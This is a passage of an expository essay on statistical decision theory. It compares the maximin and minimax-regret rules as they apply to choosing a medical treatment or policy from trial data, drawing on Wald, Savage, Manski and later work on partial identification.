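The rule forecasts by moving the observed share of heads part of the way towards one half. The adjustment shrinks as the number of tosses grows. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast is about 0.864, which is one eleventh of the way from 0.9 to 0.5.

The average regret of this rule is the same for every p:

1/[4(1 + √n)²].

A formula from Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, shows why. If a forecaster gives weight w to one half and weight 1 − w to the observed share of heads, her average squared error is

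(1 − w)²p(1 − p)/n + w²(p − 1/2)².

The first term comes from chance variation in the tosses, and the second from the pull towards one half. The regret rule uses w = 1/(1 + √n), which makes the multipliers of p(1 − p) and (p − 1/2)² both equal to 1/(1 + √n)². Since p(1 − p) + (p − 1/2)² is always 1/4, the sum of the two terms does not depend on p.

With 100 tosses, the regret rule has a regret of about 0.002 for any coin. Ignoring the tosses and always announcing one half has a regret of 0.16 if p is 0.9. It does better than the regret rule only if the coin is nearly fair, with p between about 0.455 and 0.545.

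Savage concluded that the charges of ultrapessimism and of ignoring evidence are valid against the payoff version of minimax but irrelevant to the regret version. He had other objections to the regret version, though, and in 1961 he called the whole minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure" (quoted in Giocoli).

### How far the objection applies to Wald

If the best attainable payoff is the same in every state, each option's largest regret equals that payoff minus the option's worst-case payoff, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the worst-case payoff. Maximin and minimax regret can therefore recommend different choices only if the best attainable payoff varies across states. In the treatment example, it ranges from 0.5, when the innovation is no better than the status quo, to 0.9.

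One of Savage's examples shows how much this can matter. A person has to guess whether a set of three coins is two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A wrong guess costs her 8. For a fee of 1, she may look at one coin before guessing. Whatever she guesses, she also pays a tax of 10 if there is only one penny and receives a bonus of 20 if there is only one dime.

The tax and the bonus don't affect her regret because they don't depend on her decision. Under minimax regret, she pays the fee, looks at a coin chosen at random, and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind. She is wrong only if she picked the odd coin, which has probability 1/3, so her regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. If she instead guessed by flipping a fair coin, without paying to look, her regret would be 4.

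Savage did not work out the maximin choice, but it follows from the same numbers. Because of the tax, her payoff cannot exceed −10 if the odd coin is a penny. She can guarantee −10 by guessing "penny" without looking, since even a wrong guess leaves her with 20 − 8 = 12. Any plan that might lead her to guess "dime" risks a payoff below −10 when the odd coin is a penny, so she would guess "penny" even if looking were free. Without the tax and the bonus, the best attainable payoff is 0 in every state, so maximin agrees with minimax regret and she pays to look.

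Wald usually had in mind problems without such a tax or bonus. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, an article with the same title as his later book, Wald (1949) interprets the weight as the loss the statistician suffers by making a particular decision in a particular state. He also discusses simplified weights of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. On that scale the best attainable payoff is always 0, and even the ladder example causes no trouble, because obeying the 5% test has a worst case of −0.05, while always replacing the ladder has a worst case of −1.

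Wald added the expected cost of the experiment to the risk, but the lowest attainable risk would still be zero, because someone who knew the state could make the right decision without experimenting.

According to Savage, Wald strictly speaking always stated his rule for negative income, which is payoff with its sign reversed, and as far as Savage knew never mentioned the regret version in print. But Wald made it clear that he considered the typical problem to be one where the best payoff in each state is zero, and in such problems the two versions coincide. Savage therefore assumed that the regret version was Wald's idea, until Wald told him that it was Savage's invention and expressed tentative sympathy for it. Savage still declined most of the credit, because he thought Wald had "more than foreshadowed" the idea.

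Giocoli seems to apply the charge of ultrapessimism to the case where the best payoff is zero. On Savage's 1954 account, that is the case where the charge fails, because the payoffs are then already regrets with their signs reversed.

Savage's objection therefore has little force in the problems Wald considered typical, but it does apply to the rule as he stated it. Wald described a best payoff of zero as typical, but did not make it a condition for using the rule. He may have seen no need to, since the choice between the versions makes almost no difference to the mathematics. The choice does matter to someone who has to act on the result, and Savage says Wald was characteristically reluctant to commit himself on such questions.

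A user could easily mistake the fine in the coin forecast for a loss in Wald's sense, because it is never negative and is zero for a perfect forecast. But even the best forecaster should expect to pay p(1 − p), because she cannot foresee how the next toss will land. A statistician who applied Wald's rule without first subtracting this unavoidable part would ignore the tosses. If the task were instead to estimate p, with a fine of (p̂ − p)², the lowest attainable fine would be zero for every coin, and the rule would use the tosses.

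The objection applies fully to treatment choice, because planners usually measure welfare by the average outcome, and the best attainable average depends on the state. Manski was still warning in 2026 that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. A planner who applies maximin to recovery rates on Wald's authority is using it on a kind of problem that Wald did not treat as typical.

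## Why trial data cannot change a maximin choice

The man with the ladder knew his test's error rate. A planner choosing between treatments usually has a trial instead, in which some patients receive the new treatment and some of those patients recover. If she applies maximin to recovery rates, she will ignore the trial for the same reason that he ignored his test.

### A trial of one patient

Suppose the planner gives the innovation to a single patient. If the patient recovers, she adopts the innovation for everyone. Otherwise she keeps the status quo, which cures half of all patients. The innovation cures each patient with unknown probability b, so she adopts it with probability b, and adopting it changes the recovery rate by b − 0.5. Her expected welfare is

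0.5 + (b − 0.5)b.

If the innovation is adopted only when the one trial patient recovers, the expected recovery rate is 0.86 if b, the innovation's true recovery rate, is 0.9, but only 0.44 if b is 0.3. If b could be anything between 0 and 1, the lowest expected rate is 0.4375, at b = 0.25. When b is much lower than that, the trial patient will probably not recover, so the innovation will probably not be adopted. When b is closer to 0.5, adopting the innovation by mistake lowers the recovery rate only slightly. Never adopting gives 0.5 whatever b is, so it is the maximin choice.

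A planner with a prior could find even this tiny trial useful. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives a formula for updating a common family of priors. If the planner initially considers all values of b between 0 and 1 equally likely, one recovery raises her expected value of b from 1/2 to 2/3, so she adopts. Averaged over that prior, adopting after a success gives an expected welfare of 0.583, compared with 0.5 for never adopting.

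Dominance does not decide between the two plans. Manski and Tetenov (2007), in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*, describe the undominated rules for a trial with one patient and b strictly between 0 and 1. Under these rules, the planner either gives everyone the innovation after a success and any share of people after a failure, or gives nobody the innovation after a failure and any share of people after a success. Never adopting is the rule of the second type in which the share after a success is zero.

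### Larger trials

Now let the trial have N patients, of whom n recover, and let d(n) be the share of the population that then gets the innovation. Expected welfare is

0.5 + (b − 0.5)·E<sub>b</sub>[d(n)],

where E<sub>b</sub>[d(n)] is the average share across all the results the trial could produce if the innovation's cure rate is b. Suppose the planner adopts the innovation if more than half of the trial patients recover, and b is between 0.3 and 0.9 as before.

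| Patients in the trial | Worst value of b | Worst-case welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.4400 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.4565 |
| 101 | 0.46 | 0.4916 |
| 10,001 | 0.496 | 0.4992 |

If the trial is a hundred times larger, expected welfare falls short of 0.5 by only about a tenth as much, but no finite trial removes the shortfall. The benefits of using the data are much larger than this shortfall. With 101 patients and b = 0.6, the planner adopts with probability 0.98 and her expected welfare is about 0.598.

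She could also demand stronger evidence. Manski notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process relies on one-sided hypothesis tests, in which a new drug must produce a result that would rarely occur by chance alone. In a trial of 100 patients, a test at the 5% level would require 59 recoveries. The worst-case welfare under this rule is about 0.4996, still below the 0.5 from never adopting. If she adopted only after ten recoveries out of ten, the shortfall would be about 0.00002, and never adopting would still rank higher under maximin.

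When b is strictly between 0 and 1, every number of recoveries from 0 to N has some chance of occurring. Any rule that gives people the innovation after at least one of these results therefore has some chance of doing so when b is 0.3, which brings its expected welfare in that state below 0.5. Only a rule that never adopts the innovation guarantees expected welfare of 0.5. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, proved this result for a status quo whose average outcome the planner knows.

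As in the ladder example, waiting for the trial result does not help. If b were 0.3, the chance of seeing 90 or more recoveries in 100 patients would be less than one in 10<sup>35</sup>. But even after seeing that many recoveries, the planner's worst case stays the same unless she first removes from her list of states the values of b that make the result so unlikely.

Least favourable priors give another explanation. In the running example, one such prior assigns probability 1 to b = 0.3. Someone with this prior would learn nothing from a trial and would value every decision rule at 0.5 or less, so no use of the data can raise the guarantee above 0.5.

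As in the choice without data, the conclusion is the same if the planner values recovery rates by some increasing function f. If b is 0.3, the planner gets less than f(0.5) after any trial result that leads to some adoption, and exactly f(0.5) after any other result. Even a planner who likes risk would therefore never adopt under maximin.

The result does depend on Wald's framework averaging over samples, which lets a very unlikely mistake lower a rule's score. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) considers scoring each rule by a quantile of its payoff instead. For example, the planner could use the payoff that a rule equals or exceeds in at least 95% of samples. The 5% test then has a worst case of 0.5, because an inferior innovation passes it less than 5% of the time. The test ties with never adopting, so maximin would no longer require her to ignore the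 trial.

### The general result and its proof

José Luis Montiel Olea, Chen Qiu and Jörg Stoye extend Manski's result to a status quo whose value varies, in Theorem 2 of *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Let a(s) be the payoff of the status quo in state s and b(s) the payoff of the innovation. Suppose the innovation is no better than the status quo in at least one state, and

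min over all s of a(s) = min over s with b(s) ≤ a(s) of a(s).

This is the condition given earlier in words: the status quo reaches its lowest payoff in some state where the innovation is no better. *Then never adopting is a maximin choice, whatever data the planner will see.*

To prove this, take any decision rule that gives a share d(x) of the population the innovation when the data are x. Its payoff in state s is

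a(s) + [b(s) − a(s)]·E<sub>s</sub>[d(x)].

In the states where the innovation is no better, the term in square brackets is zero or negative. The average share E<sub>s</sub>[d(x)] cannot be negative, so the rule's payoff in those states is at most a(s). A rule's worst case over all states cannot be higher than its worst case over some of them, which gives

worst case of the rule ≤ min over s with b(s) ≤ a(s) of a(s).

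By the condition, the right-hand side equals the status quo's lowest payoff over all states. Never adopting guarantees that amount, so no rule can guarantee more.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye state the theorem for data with normally distributed errors, but the proof requires only that a share cannot be negative, so it covers trials of any size and design. In the running example, a(s) is 0.5 in every state, so the condition holds.

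The theorem allows other rules to tie with never adopting. As with a perfect test of the ladder, a planner using maximin could follow a trial that revealed b exactly, but not one that could mislead. If the status quo has its lowest payoff in a state where the innovation is strictly worse, any rule that might adopt the innovation in that state guarantees less than never adopting it. In an ordinary trial, where any result could occur in any state, never adopting is then the only maximin choice.

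### When the condition fails

In the earlier example with two strains of a disease, the status quo is worth 0.2 against strain 1 and 0.5 against strain 2, while the innovation is worth 0.6 and 0.4. The status quo's worst case is 0.2, but the innovation is inferior only against strain 2, where the status quo is worth 0.5, so the condition fails.

Suppose the planner can use a laboratory test that identifies the strain correctly 90% of the time. If she uses the innovation when the test indicates strain 1 and the status quo otherwise, her expected welfare is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 under strain 1 and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.49 under strain 2.

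| Plan | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on the innovation, no test | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Follow the test | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Innovation for 81% if the test indicates strain 1, otherwise for nobody | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

The test raises the guarantee from 0.44 to 0.492, so maximin uses evidence in this case. A better test would raise the guarantee further, but never above 0.5. The first half of the proof holds even when the condition fails, and it shows that no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest payoff in the states where the innovation is no better.

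A maximin planner still responds too cautiously to the test. When the test indicates strain 1, she withholds the innovation from 19% of patients, although it triples the recovery rate against that strain. Compared with always following the test, she gives up 0.068 under strain 1 to gain 0.002 under strain 2.

Even when the condition fails, data may not matter, because the planner may ignore them and always adopt the innovation. Suppose again that the status quo is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, the innovation is worth between 0.45 and 0.9, and every combination is possible. The status quo's worst case is 0.4, but it is worth at least 0.45 whenever the innovation is no better, so the condition fails. The theorem applies with the two treatments exchanged, because the innovation's worst case, 0.45, can occur when the status quo is worth only 0.4. Always adopting the innovation is therefore a maximin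 choice, and even a large trial in which the status quo did clearly better would not change it.

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* argues that maximin typically ignores data when both treatments are uncertain. Suppose the status quo has the higher worst case. The paper argues that a rule that responds to data must then have a lower worst case than always choosing the status quo, because it sometimes picks the innovation in a state where the innovation is worth less than the status quo's worst case.

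This argument works if both treatments can be at their worst in the same state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.8 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, while the innovation is worth 0.3 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The status quo has the higher worst case, 0.4 against 0.3. A planner who follows a test that identifies the state correctly 90% of the time averages 0.75 in the first state and 0.85 in the second. In the first state she occasionally picks the innovation and gets only 0.3, but she usually picks the status quo and gets 0.8, so her average stays far above 0.4.

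### When every decision rule is maximin

Maximin is indifferent among all splits of the population when the planner cannot rule out that neither treatment cures anyone. Trial data do not change this. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, point out that if there is a possible state in which both treatments give everybody the worst possible outcome, every decision rule is a maximin choice.

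The tied rules include perverse ones. For example, the planner could run a trial of both treatments, with equal numbers of patients, and then give everyone the treatment that did worse. Dominance would exclude this rule, since choosing the one that did better is at least as good in every state, but maximin ranks the two equally. Guggenberger and colleagues show that the same problem arises when the planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average.

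A small change in the assumptions can break the tie in either direction. Suppose the planner learns that the status quo cures at least 1% of patients, while both treatments could still have their lowest possible cure rates at the same time. Under maximin, she should keep the status quo whatever an ordinary trial shows. If she had learned the same about the innovation instead, she should always adopt it. Her choice would depend entirely on which treatment had the slightly higher lower bound, although planners often know little about such extreme cases.

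### Extrapolating from trials abroad

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye consider a planner who is deciding whether to introduce a policy in her country but has estimates of its effect only from other countries. She assumes that the effect in her country differs from the effect in another by at most C × D, where D measures how different the two countries are in characteristics such as income, and C is a number she knows.

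Set the payoff of the status quo at 0, so that the policy's payoff is its effect at home, μ<sub>0</sub>. The effect in country i is μ<sub>i</sub>, and the planner sees an estimate of it with a normally distributed error. Even if she knew every μ<sub>i</sub> exactly, she could conclude only that μ<sub>0</sub> lies between

max over i of (μ<sub>i</sub> − C·D<sub>i</sub>) and min over i of (μ<sub>i</sub> + C·D<sub>i</sub>).

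Even unlimited data would only bound the quantity she cares about, which is called *partial identification*. In an illustration with two foreign countries, C is 2.5 and the distances are 7.5 and 7.9. The effect at home can then differ from the effect in the nearer country by up to 18.75, and from the effect in the other by up to 19.75. If the true effects abroad were 10 and 12, the effect at home could be anywhere from −7.75 to 28.75.

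Since the status quo is worth 0 in every state and the policy is harmful in some, the theorem applies. The planner can guarantee 0 by never adopting the policy, and cannot guarantee more by using the foreign estimates.

If she knew that the true effects in both foreign countries were 25, she could rule out harm at home, where the effect would be at least 6.25. But she sees only estimates. Suppose she adopts the policy if the estimate from the nearer country is above 18.75, the point at which her estimated lower bound becomes positive. The standard error of that estimate is 3.9 in the illustration. In the worst state, the policy does harm of about 2.9 at home and the true effect in the nearer country is just under 16. The estimate still exceeds 18.75 with probability 0.23, so her expected loss is about 0.66. A more precise estimate would shrink this loss without eliminating it, so maximin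 rejects the rule.

Some caution is sensible here. If the planner adopted the policy whenever the nearer country's estimate was positive, her expected loss in the worst state would be about 12.5. More precise estimates would increase this loss, because a policy that did harm of almost 18.75 at home could still have a slightly positive effect in the nearer country, and a very precise estimate would then lead her to adopt it almost every time. Requiring an estimate above 18.75 reduces the worst-case expected loss to 0.66 and still lets very good results abroad change her decision. Under maximin, she gives up that possibility to avoid the remaining loss.

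*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* also proves that in problems of this kind no decision rule dominates another, so she cannot use dominance to choose among these rules.

### Paying for a trial

If a trial cannot change the planner's choice, she has no reason to pay for it. In the running example, this is true even of a perfect trial, which would reveal everything that unlimited data could. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* measures the value of that knowledge by how much it raises the welfare the planner can guarantee. The guarantee would rise by 0.4 if the trial showed that b was 0.9, but would not rise at all if it showed that b was 0.5 or less. She cannot rule out the second result before the trial, so running a trial that costs c in units of welfare lowers her guarantee from 0.5 to 0.5 − c. Under maximin, she would therefore refuse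 the trial if c were positive.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, set aside the worst-case criterion because of this kind of result. They study a planner who has an estimate of a policy's effect and can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay for a follow-up study before deciding. Minimizing the worst-case expected loss has what they call a "trivial solution", which is never to approve the policy. They instead use minimax regret, which lets them calculate the most a follow-up study can cost and still be worthwhile.

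They apply this method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each programme would cost $10 million to roll out. The median break-even cost of a follow-up study is about $3,500. The mean is much higher, about $310,000, because a few programmes have effects that are uncertain and potentially large. Under maximin, the break-even cost would be zero for all 42.

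## Minimax regret and its costs

Epanomeritakis and Viviano could assign a value to a follow-up study because minimax regret accounts for both the loss from rejecting a good policy and the loss from adopting a bad one. When the status quo has a known value, maximin accounts only for the loss from adopting a bad policy.

### Regret in the running example

The status quo cures half of all patients, and the innovation cures a share b between 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose the planner gives the innovation to a share d of patients. If b is below 0.5, she should have given it to nobody, and her regret is d(0.5 − b). If b is above 0.5, she should have given it to everyone, and her regret is (1 − d)(b − 0.5). These regrets are largest at b = 0.3 and b = 0.9, so she has to compare only those two states.

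| Who gets the innovation | Regret if b = 0.3 | Regret if b = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two thirds of patients | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

A higher share raises the regret in the first state and lowers it in the second. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal, at 0.2d = 0.4(1 − d), which gives d = 2/3. For a status quo worth a and an innovation worth between L and U, with a between them, the same steps give

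d = (U − a)/(U − L), with a largest regret of (U − a)(a − L)/(U − L).

Under minimax regret, the status quo loses its advantage because the best attainable payoff differs between the states. It is 0.5 if b = 0.3 and 0.9 if b = 0.9. Keeping the old treatment yields 0.5 in both states, so its regret is 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

The sizes of the possible gain and loss also matter again. With L = 0.499, the planner gives the innovation to 99.8% of patients, where maximin would give it to none. If L is 0.3 but U is only 0.51, she gives it to about 5%. If she has to treat everyone alike in the original example, she adopts the innovation, because her largest possible regret is 0.2 if she adopts it and 0.4 if she doesn't.

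### Why regret rules follow trial data

Now let b be anything between 0 and 1, and let the planner run the trial with one patient. If she never adopts the innovation, her largest regret is 0.5, which occurs when the innovation cures everybody. Adopting only if the trial patient recovers cuts the largest regret to 0.0625. When b is below 0.5, she adopts by mistake with probability b, so her regret is b(0.5 − b), which is at most 0.0625, at b = 0.25. When b is above 0.5, she wrongly rejects the innovation with probability 1 − b, and her regret is again at most 0.0625, at b = 0.75.

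No other rule for this trial has a lower maximum regret. Guggenberger and colleagues describe the usual way to prove such results, which is to imagine a game in which Nature's payoff is the planner's regret. The mathematician guesses a prior for Nature and checks that neither player could gain by changing strategy. Here the right guess is that Nature sets b to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. A recovery then raises the expected value of b to 0.625 and a failure lowers it to 0.375, so the planner's best reply is to adopt only after a recovery. Under that rule, regret is highest when b is 0.25 or 0.75, so Nature cannot gain by changing strategy either.

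The game also explains why the planner uses the data. As Guggenberger and colleagues point out, Nature needs a large difference between the treatments to cause a large regret, but a large difference is easy to detect in a sample. In the maximin version, Nature faces no such trade-off because it can set b below 0.5, and then nothing the planner learns can raise her payoff above 0.5.

In a larger trial of 101 patients, the rule of adopting the innovation if more than half of the patients recover has a worst-case welfare of 0.4916, which is 0.0084 below the status quo. Its largest regret is also 0.0084, because with a status quo worth 0.5, wrongly rejecting a good innovation loses as much welfare as wrongly adopting an equally bad one. Maximin rejects the rule because never adopting has no shortfall. But never adopting has a largest regret of 0.4 when b can be as high as 0.9, so the rule is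 better under minimax regret.

Demanding stronger evidence looks less attractive on this scale. The 5% test on 100 patients, which requires 59 recoveries, almost never accepts an inferior innovation, but it rejects the innovation more often than not if b is 0.575. Its largest regret is about 0.043, five times that of the majority rule.

Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, worked out exact minimax regret rules for choosing between two treatments after a trial. These are often close to the "empirical success" rule, which picks the treatment with the better average outcome in the trial, but they differ noticeably in small trials and under some trial designs. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* credits Canner (1970), Tetenov (2012) and Stoye with finding cases where the minimax regret rule is essentially unique and does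 not randomize.

The trials can be surprisingly small. In *ELEVEN*, Schlag (2006) considers someone who must recommend one of two treatments and knows only that every outcome lies between 0 and 1. Eleven tests are enough to limit the error to 5%. Proofs of this kind often start with outcomes that are either successes or failures, then cover other outcomes by converting them at random. For example, an outcome of 0.7 becomes a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise, which leaves the average unchanged.

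The man with the ladder also gains from better evidence. If his test is wrong with probability ε, the largest regret from following it is 9ε, or 0.45 for the 5% test. Running three such tests and following the majority reduces the largest regret to about 0.065. Regret rules use the data in these problems, although they can ignore it in some others.

### Options that nobody uses

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* quotes his argument that the rule may select one of four options, but a different one if an option it did not select is removed. Chernoff thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a requirement economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

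Suppose a third treatment, C, becomes available in the running example. Its value lies between 0 and 0.7 and can occur with any possible value of the innovation. Two states now determine the planner's largest regret.

| Who gets the innovation | Innovation 0.9, C 0 | Innovation 0.3, C 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of patients | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One third of patients | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

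The minimax-regret plan is now to give the innovation to one third of patients, keep the rest on the status quo and give C to nobody. C affects the plan because it might have been the best treatment. If C is worth 0.7 and the innovation only 0.3, each patient on the innovation loses 0.4 compared with C, while each patient on the status quo loses 0.2. The planner therefore moves patients back to the status quo. Giving some of them C would not help, since C might cure no one. Maximin keeps everyone on the status quo whether or not C is available.

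The effect can exclude new treatments altogether. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.5 and an innovation is worth between 0.2 and 0.7. Minimax regret gives the innovation to 40% of patients. Suppose there is then a second innovation with the same range, and every combination of values is possible. If the planner gives each innovation to a share e of patients, and one turns out to be worth 0.7 and the other 0.2, her regret is 0.2 + 0.1e. This is smallest when e is zero, and unequal shares do no better, so she keeps everyone on the status quo, even though she would have used either innovation if it were the only one. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found more generally that with three or more undominated treatments, minimax regret may give everybody the same one, so it does not always split the population as it does with two treatments.

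Savage conceded that this behaviour would be absurd in a rule that claimed to find the best option. He compared it to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. But he knew of nobody who made that claim for minimax regret, which he regarded as a rule of thumb for cases where the idea of a best option is impractical. He also thought the behaviour natural in a group. If a banquet committee with differing opinions is about to agree on chicken, learning that goose is available might well lead it to compromise on duck.

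Manski replies more directly in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. Chernoff justified his requirement only by his own feeling that a reasonable rule should meet it, and Manski thinks what matters is how violating it affects welfare. No other option dominates a unique minimax regret choice, with or without the extra option on the list. Neither giving the innovation to two thirds of patients nor giving it to one third is better in every state.

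This answers the charge that menu dependence makes the planner worse off for certain. It is less reassuring when other people supply the planner's list of options. A manufacturer of the old treatment could halve the innovation's share by proposing C, knowing that nobody would receive it.

### Bets on implausible states

Minimax regret does not depend on how plausible each state is. Savage's example is a bet that pays 1 if some event happens and loses 1 if it does not. Declining the bet has a regret of 1 if the event happens, and taking it has a regret of 1 if it doesn't. Under the rule, one decides by tossing a fair coin, however likely the event is, because this reduces the largest expected regret to one half.

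In 1954, Savage imagined an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. He expected his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. But someone who follows minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to bet on it.

For uneven odds, the chance of taking the bet is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. The same formula gives the innovation's share in the running example, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. The planner would give the innovation to two thirds of patients even if every doctor she consulted thought a cure rate of 0.9 was barely conceivable. She could exclude such values from her list of states, but then her choice would depend on exactly where she set the cutoff.

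Savage replied by limiting where the rule applies. He found it acceptable when its largest regret is small compared with what the serious alternatives could lose, leaving aside nearly incredible states. Suppose a friend urges a different option because of a tip from his broker. The chooser can answer that her choice cannot lose more than a small, known amount, and that the friend can't say the same of his. Savage thought this answer could hold up even if her rough probabilities favoured the friend's option, because such probabilities are often too vague to act on with confidence.

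He also thought that small regrets are common in practice because information is often cheap compared with what is at stake. In one of his examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is equally certain that 55% voted against it. They have to place a single joint bet on the result, and may first examine a random sample of 1,001 ballots. The sample will not change either man's mind, but both can accept a plan to bet on whichever side has the majority in it. Each thinks this plan has only about a 0.0008 chance of losing. Without the sample, they could do no better than toss a coin, which would have a one-half chance of losing.

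This defence works for the trial of 101 patients, where the largest regret is below 0.01, but it offers little support for the two-thirds split without data. The largest regret from that split is 0.133, not much less than the 0.2 from giving everyone the innovation, and a planner with even a rough view of the probabilities might reasonably choose differently.

### Estimating a proportion

Having data does not always remove the objections to the rule. Savage took his next example from Hodges and Lehmann, who attributed it to Herman Rubin. A statistician observes x successes in n trials, estimates the underlying probability p, and pays a fine equal to the square of her error.

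The usual estimate, x/n, has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/n. The minimax regret estimate, which is the same as in the coin forecast, has an average squared error of 1/[4(1 + √n)²] for every p. With 100,000 trials, the errors in millionths are as follows.

| True p | Usual estimate | Minimax regret estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.500 | 2.484 |
| 0.6 | 2.400 | 2.484 |
| 0.8 | 1.600 | 2.484 |
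| 1 | 0 | 2.484 |

The minimax regret estimate has a smaller error than the usual estimate only if p is between about 0.46 and 0.54, and even there the error is at most 0.6% smaller. At p = 0.8 it is 55% larger. The usual estimate has its largest error at p = 0.5, so the minimax regret rule lowers the error slightly around that point and raises it almost everywhere else. The man in the ladder example made a similar trade when he followed maximin, giving up 1.71 in one state to save 0.0011 in the other.

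Savage calculated that a statistician should prefer the usual estimate if she thinks the probability that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is below 0.84. She would need to be fairly sure in advance that p was close to one half to prefer the minimax regret estimate, and few people who collect 100,000 observations are that sure. Savage considered this a valid objection and further proof that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb.

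The choice of estimate makes very little difference here, though. The minimax regret estimate is never worse than the usual one by more than 2.5 millionths. In smaller samples the choice matters more, and the minimax regret estimate compares better. With 100 trials it has the smaller error whenever p is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and at p = 0.5 the usual estimate's error is 21% larger.

Jacob Wolfowitz suggested letting a statistician disregard tiny differences in her guarantee, so that she could use the usual estimate here. Savage objected that the theory gives no rule for deciding which differences are tiny. If she applied the allowance repeatedly, she would end up treating all payoffs as equal. Wolfowitz did not intend repeated use, but the theory does not rule it out.

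### When infinitely many rules tie

Minimax regret has given a single answer in the examples so far, but it may not when even unlimited data would leave the better option in doubt. The planner discussed earlier has estimates of a policy's effect in two foreign countries. The effect at home can differ from the effect in the nearer country by up to 18.75, and her estimate for that country has a standard error of 3.9. Never adopting the policy has unlimited regret because her assumptions don't limit how good the policy could be.

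*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves in its 2026 version that infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret in this problem if

C·D > √(π/2)·σ,

where C·D is the most by which the effect at home can differ from the effect in the nearest country, and σ is the standard error of the estimate from that country. In the illustration, the left side is 18.75 and the right side is about 4.9, so the condition holds easily.

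Two of the optimal rules use only the estimate from the nearer country. One increases the share of the population that gets the policy linearly, from nobody at an estimate of −18.75 to everyone at 18.75. The other follows an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches nobody or everyone.

| Estimate from the nearer country | Straight-line rule | S-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0% | 8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
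| 10 | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% |

Both rules have a maximum regret of about 9.4, which occurs when the true effect in the nearer country is zero. On average, half the population then gets the policy, and the effect at home could be as high as 18.75 or as low as −18.75. Any weighted average of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

By contrast, adopting the policy for everyone whenever the estimate is positive has a largest regret of about 12.5, the same as its largest expected loss. The sign of a noisier estimate would depend more on chance, so following it would already hedge the planner's choice. If the standard error were above about 15, the only minimax regret rule would be to adopt the policy for everyone if a certain weighted sum of the estimates was positive, with no splitting.

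Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derived an exact minimax regret rule for a broad class of such problems and found the same switch. The rule randomizes unless the range of effects compatible with the data is small relative to sampling error. Yata applied it to a programme in Burkina Faso that ranked 293 villages by a score and built primary schools in 132 of them, to decide whether to build schools in the top 20% of the remaining villages. For a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly enrolment can change with the score, the rule's choice is not to build, because the expansion would not be cost-effective. So a minimax regret planner can also reject a new policy, but here the decision depends partly on the data.

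A planner choosing among the tied rules may prefer the one that splits the population least often. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that this is the straight-line rule, at least among optimal rules in which the share getting the policy rises with the estimate along a symmetric S-shaped or straight path. In the illustration, the straight-line rule is almost exactly the formula from the running example applied to estimated bounds. If the estimate is 10, the estimated bounds on the effect at home are −8.75 and 28.75, and the share is 28.75/(28.75 + 8.75), or 77%. Everyone gets the policy when both estimated bounds are positive, and nobody does when both are negative.

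If the planner cares only about the largest regret, she can choose any of the tied rules. But two advisers could both apply minimax regret correctly to an estimate of 20, and one would recommend the policy for everybody while the other would withhold it from 8% of the population. She would need another reason to choose between them, and she could not use dominance, because no rule in this problem dominates another.

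### What maximin and minimax regret each give up

Maximin avoids menu dependence but has a different fault. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951; published version 1954) compares decision rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Three of the axioms distinguish maximin, minimax regret, and a third rule, which treats all states as equally likely and maximizes the average payoff.

| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
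|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raising every option's payoff by the same amount in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

As treatment C showed, minimax regret violates the first condition. It does satisfy a weaker version, which applies only when, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the added one. Adding such an option doesn't change the best attainable payoff in any state, so the regrets of the existing options stay the same. If C could never have cured more than half of patients, the innovation would have kept its share of two thirds.

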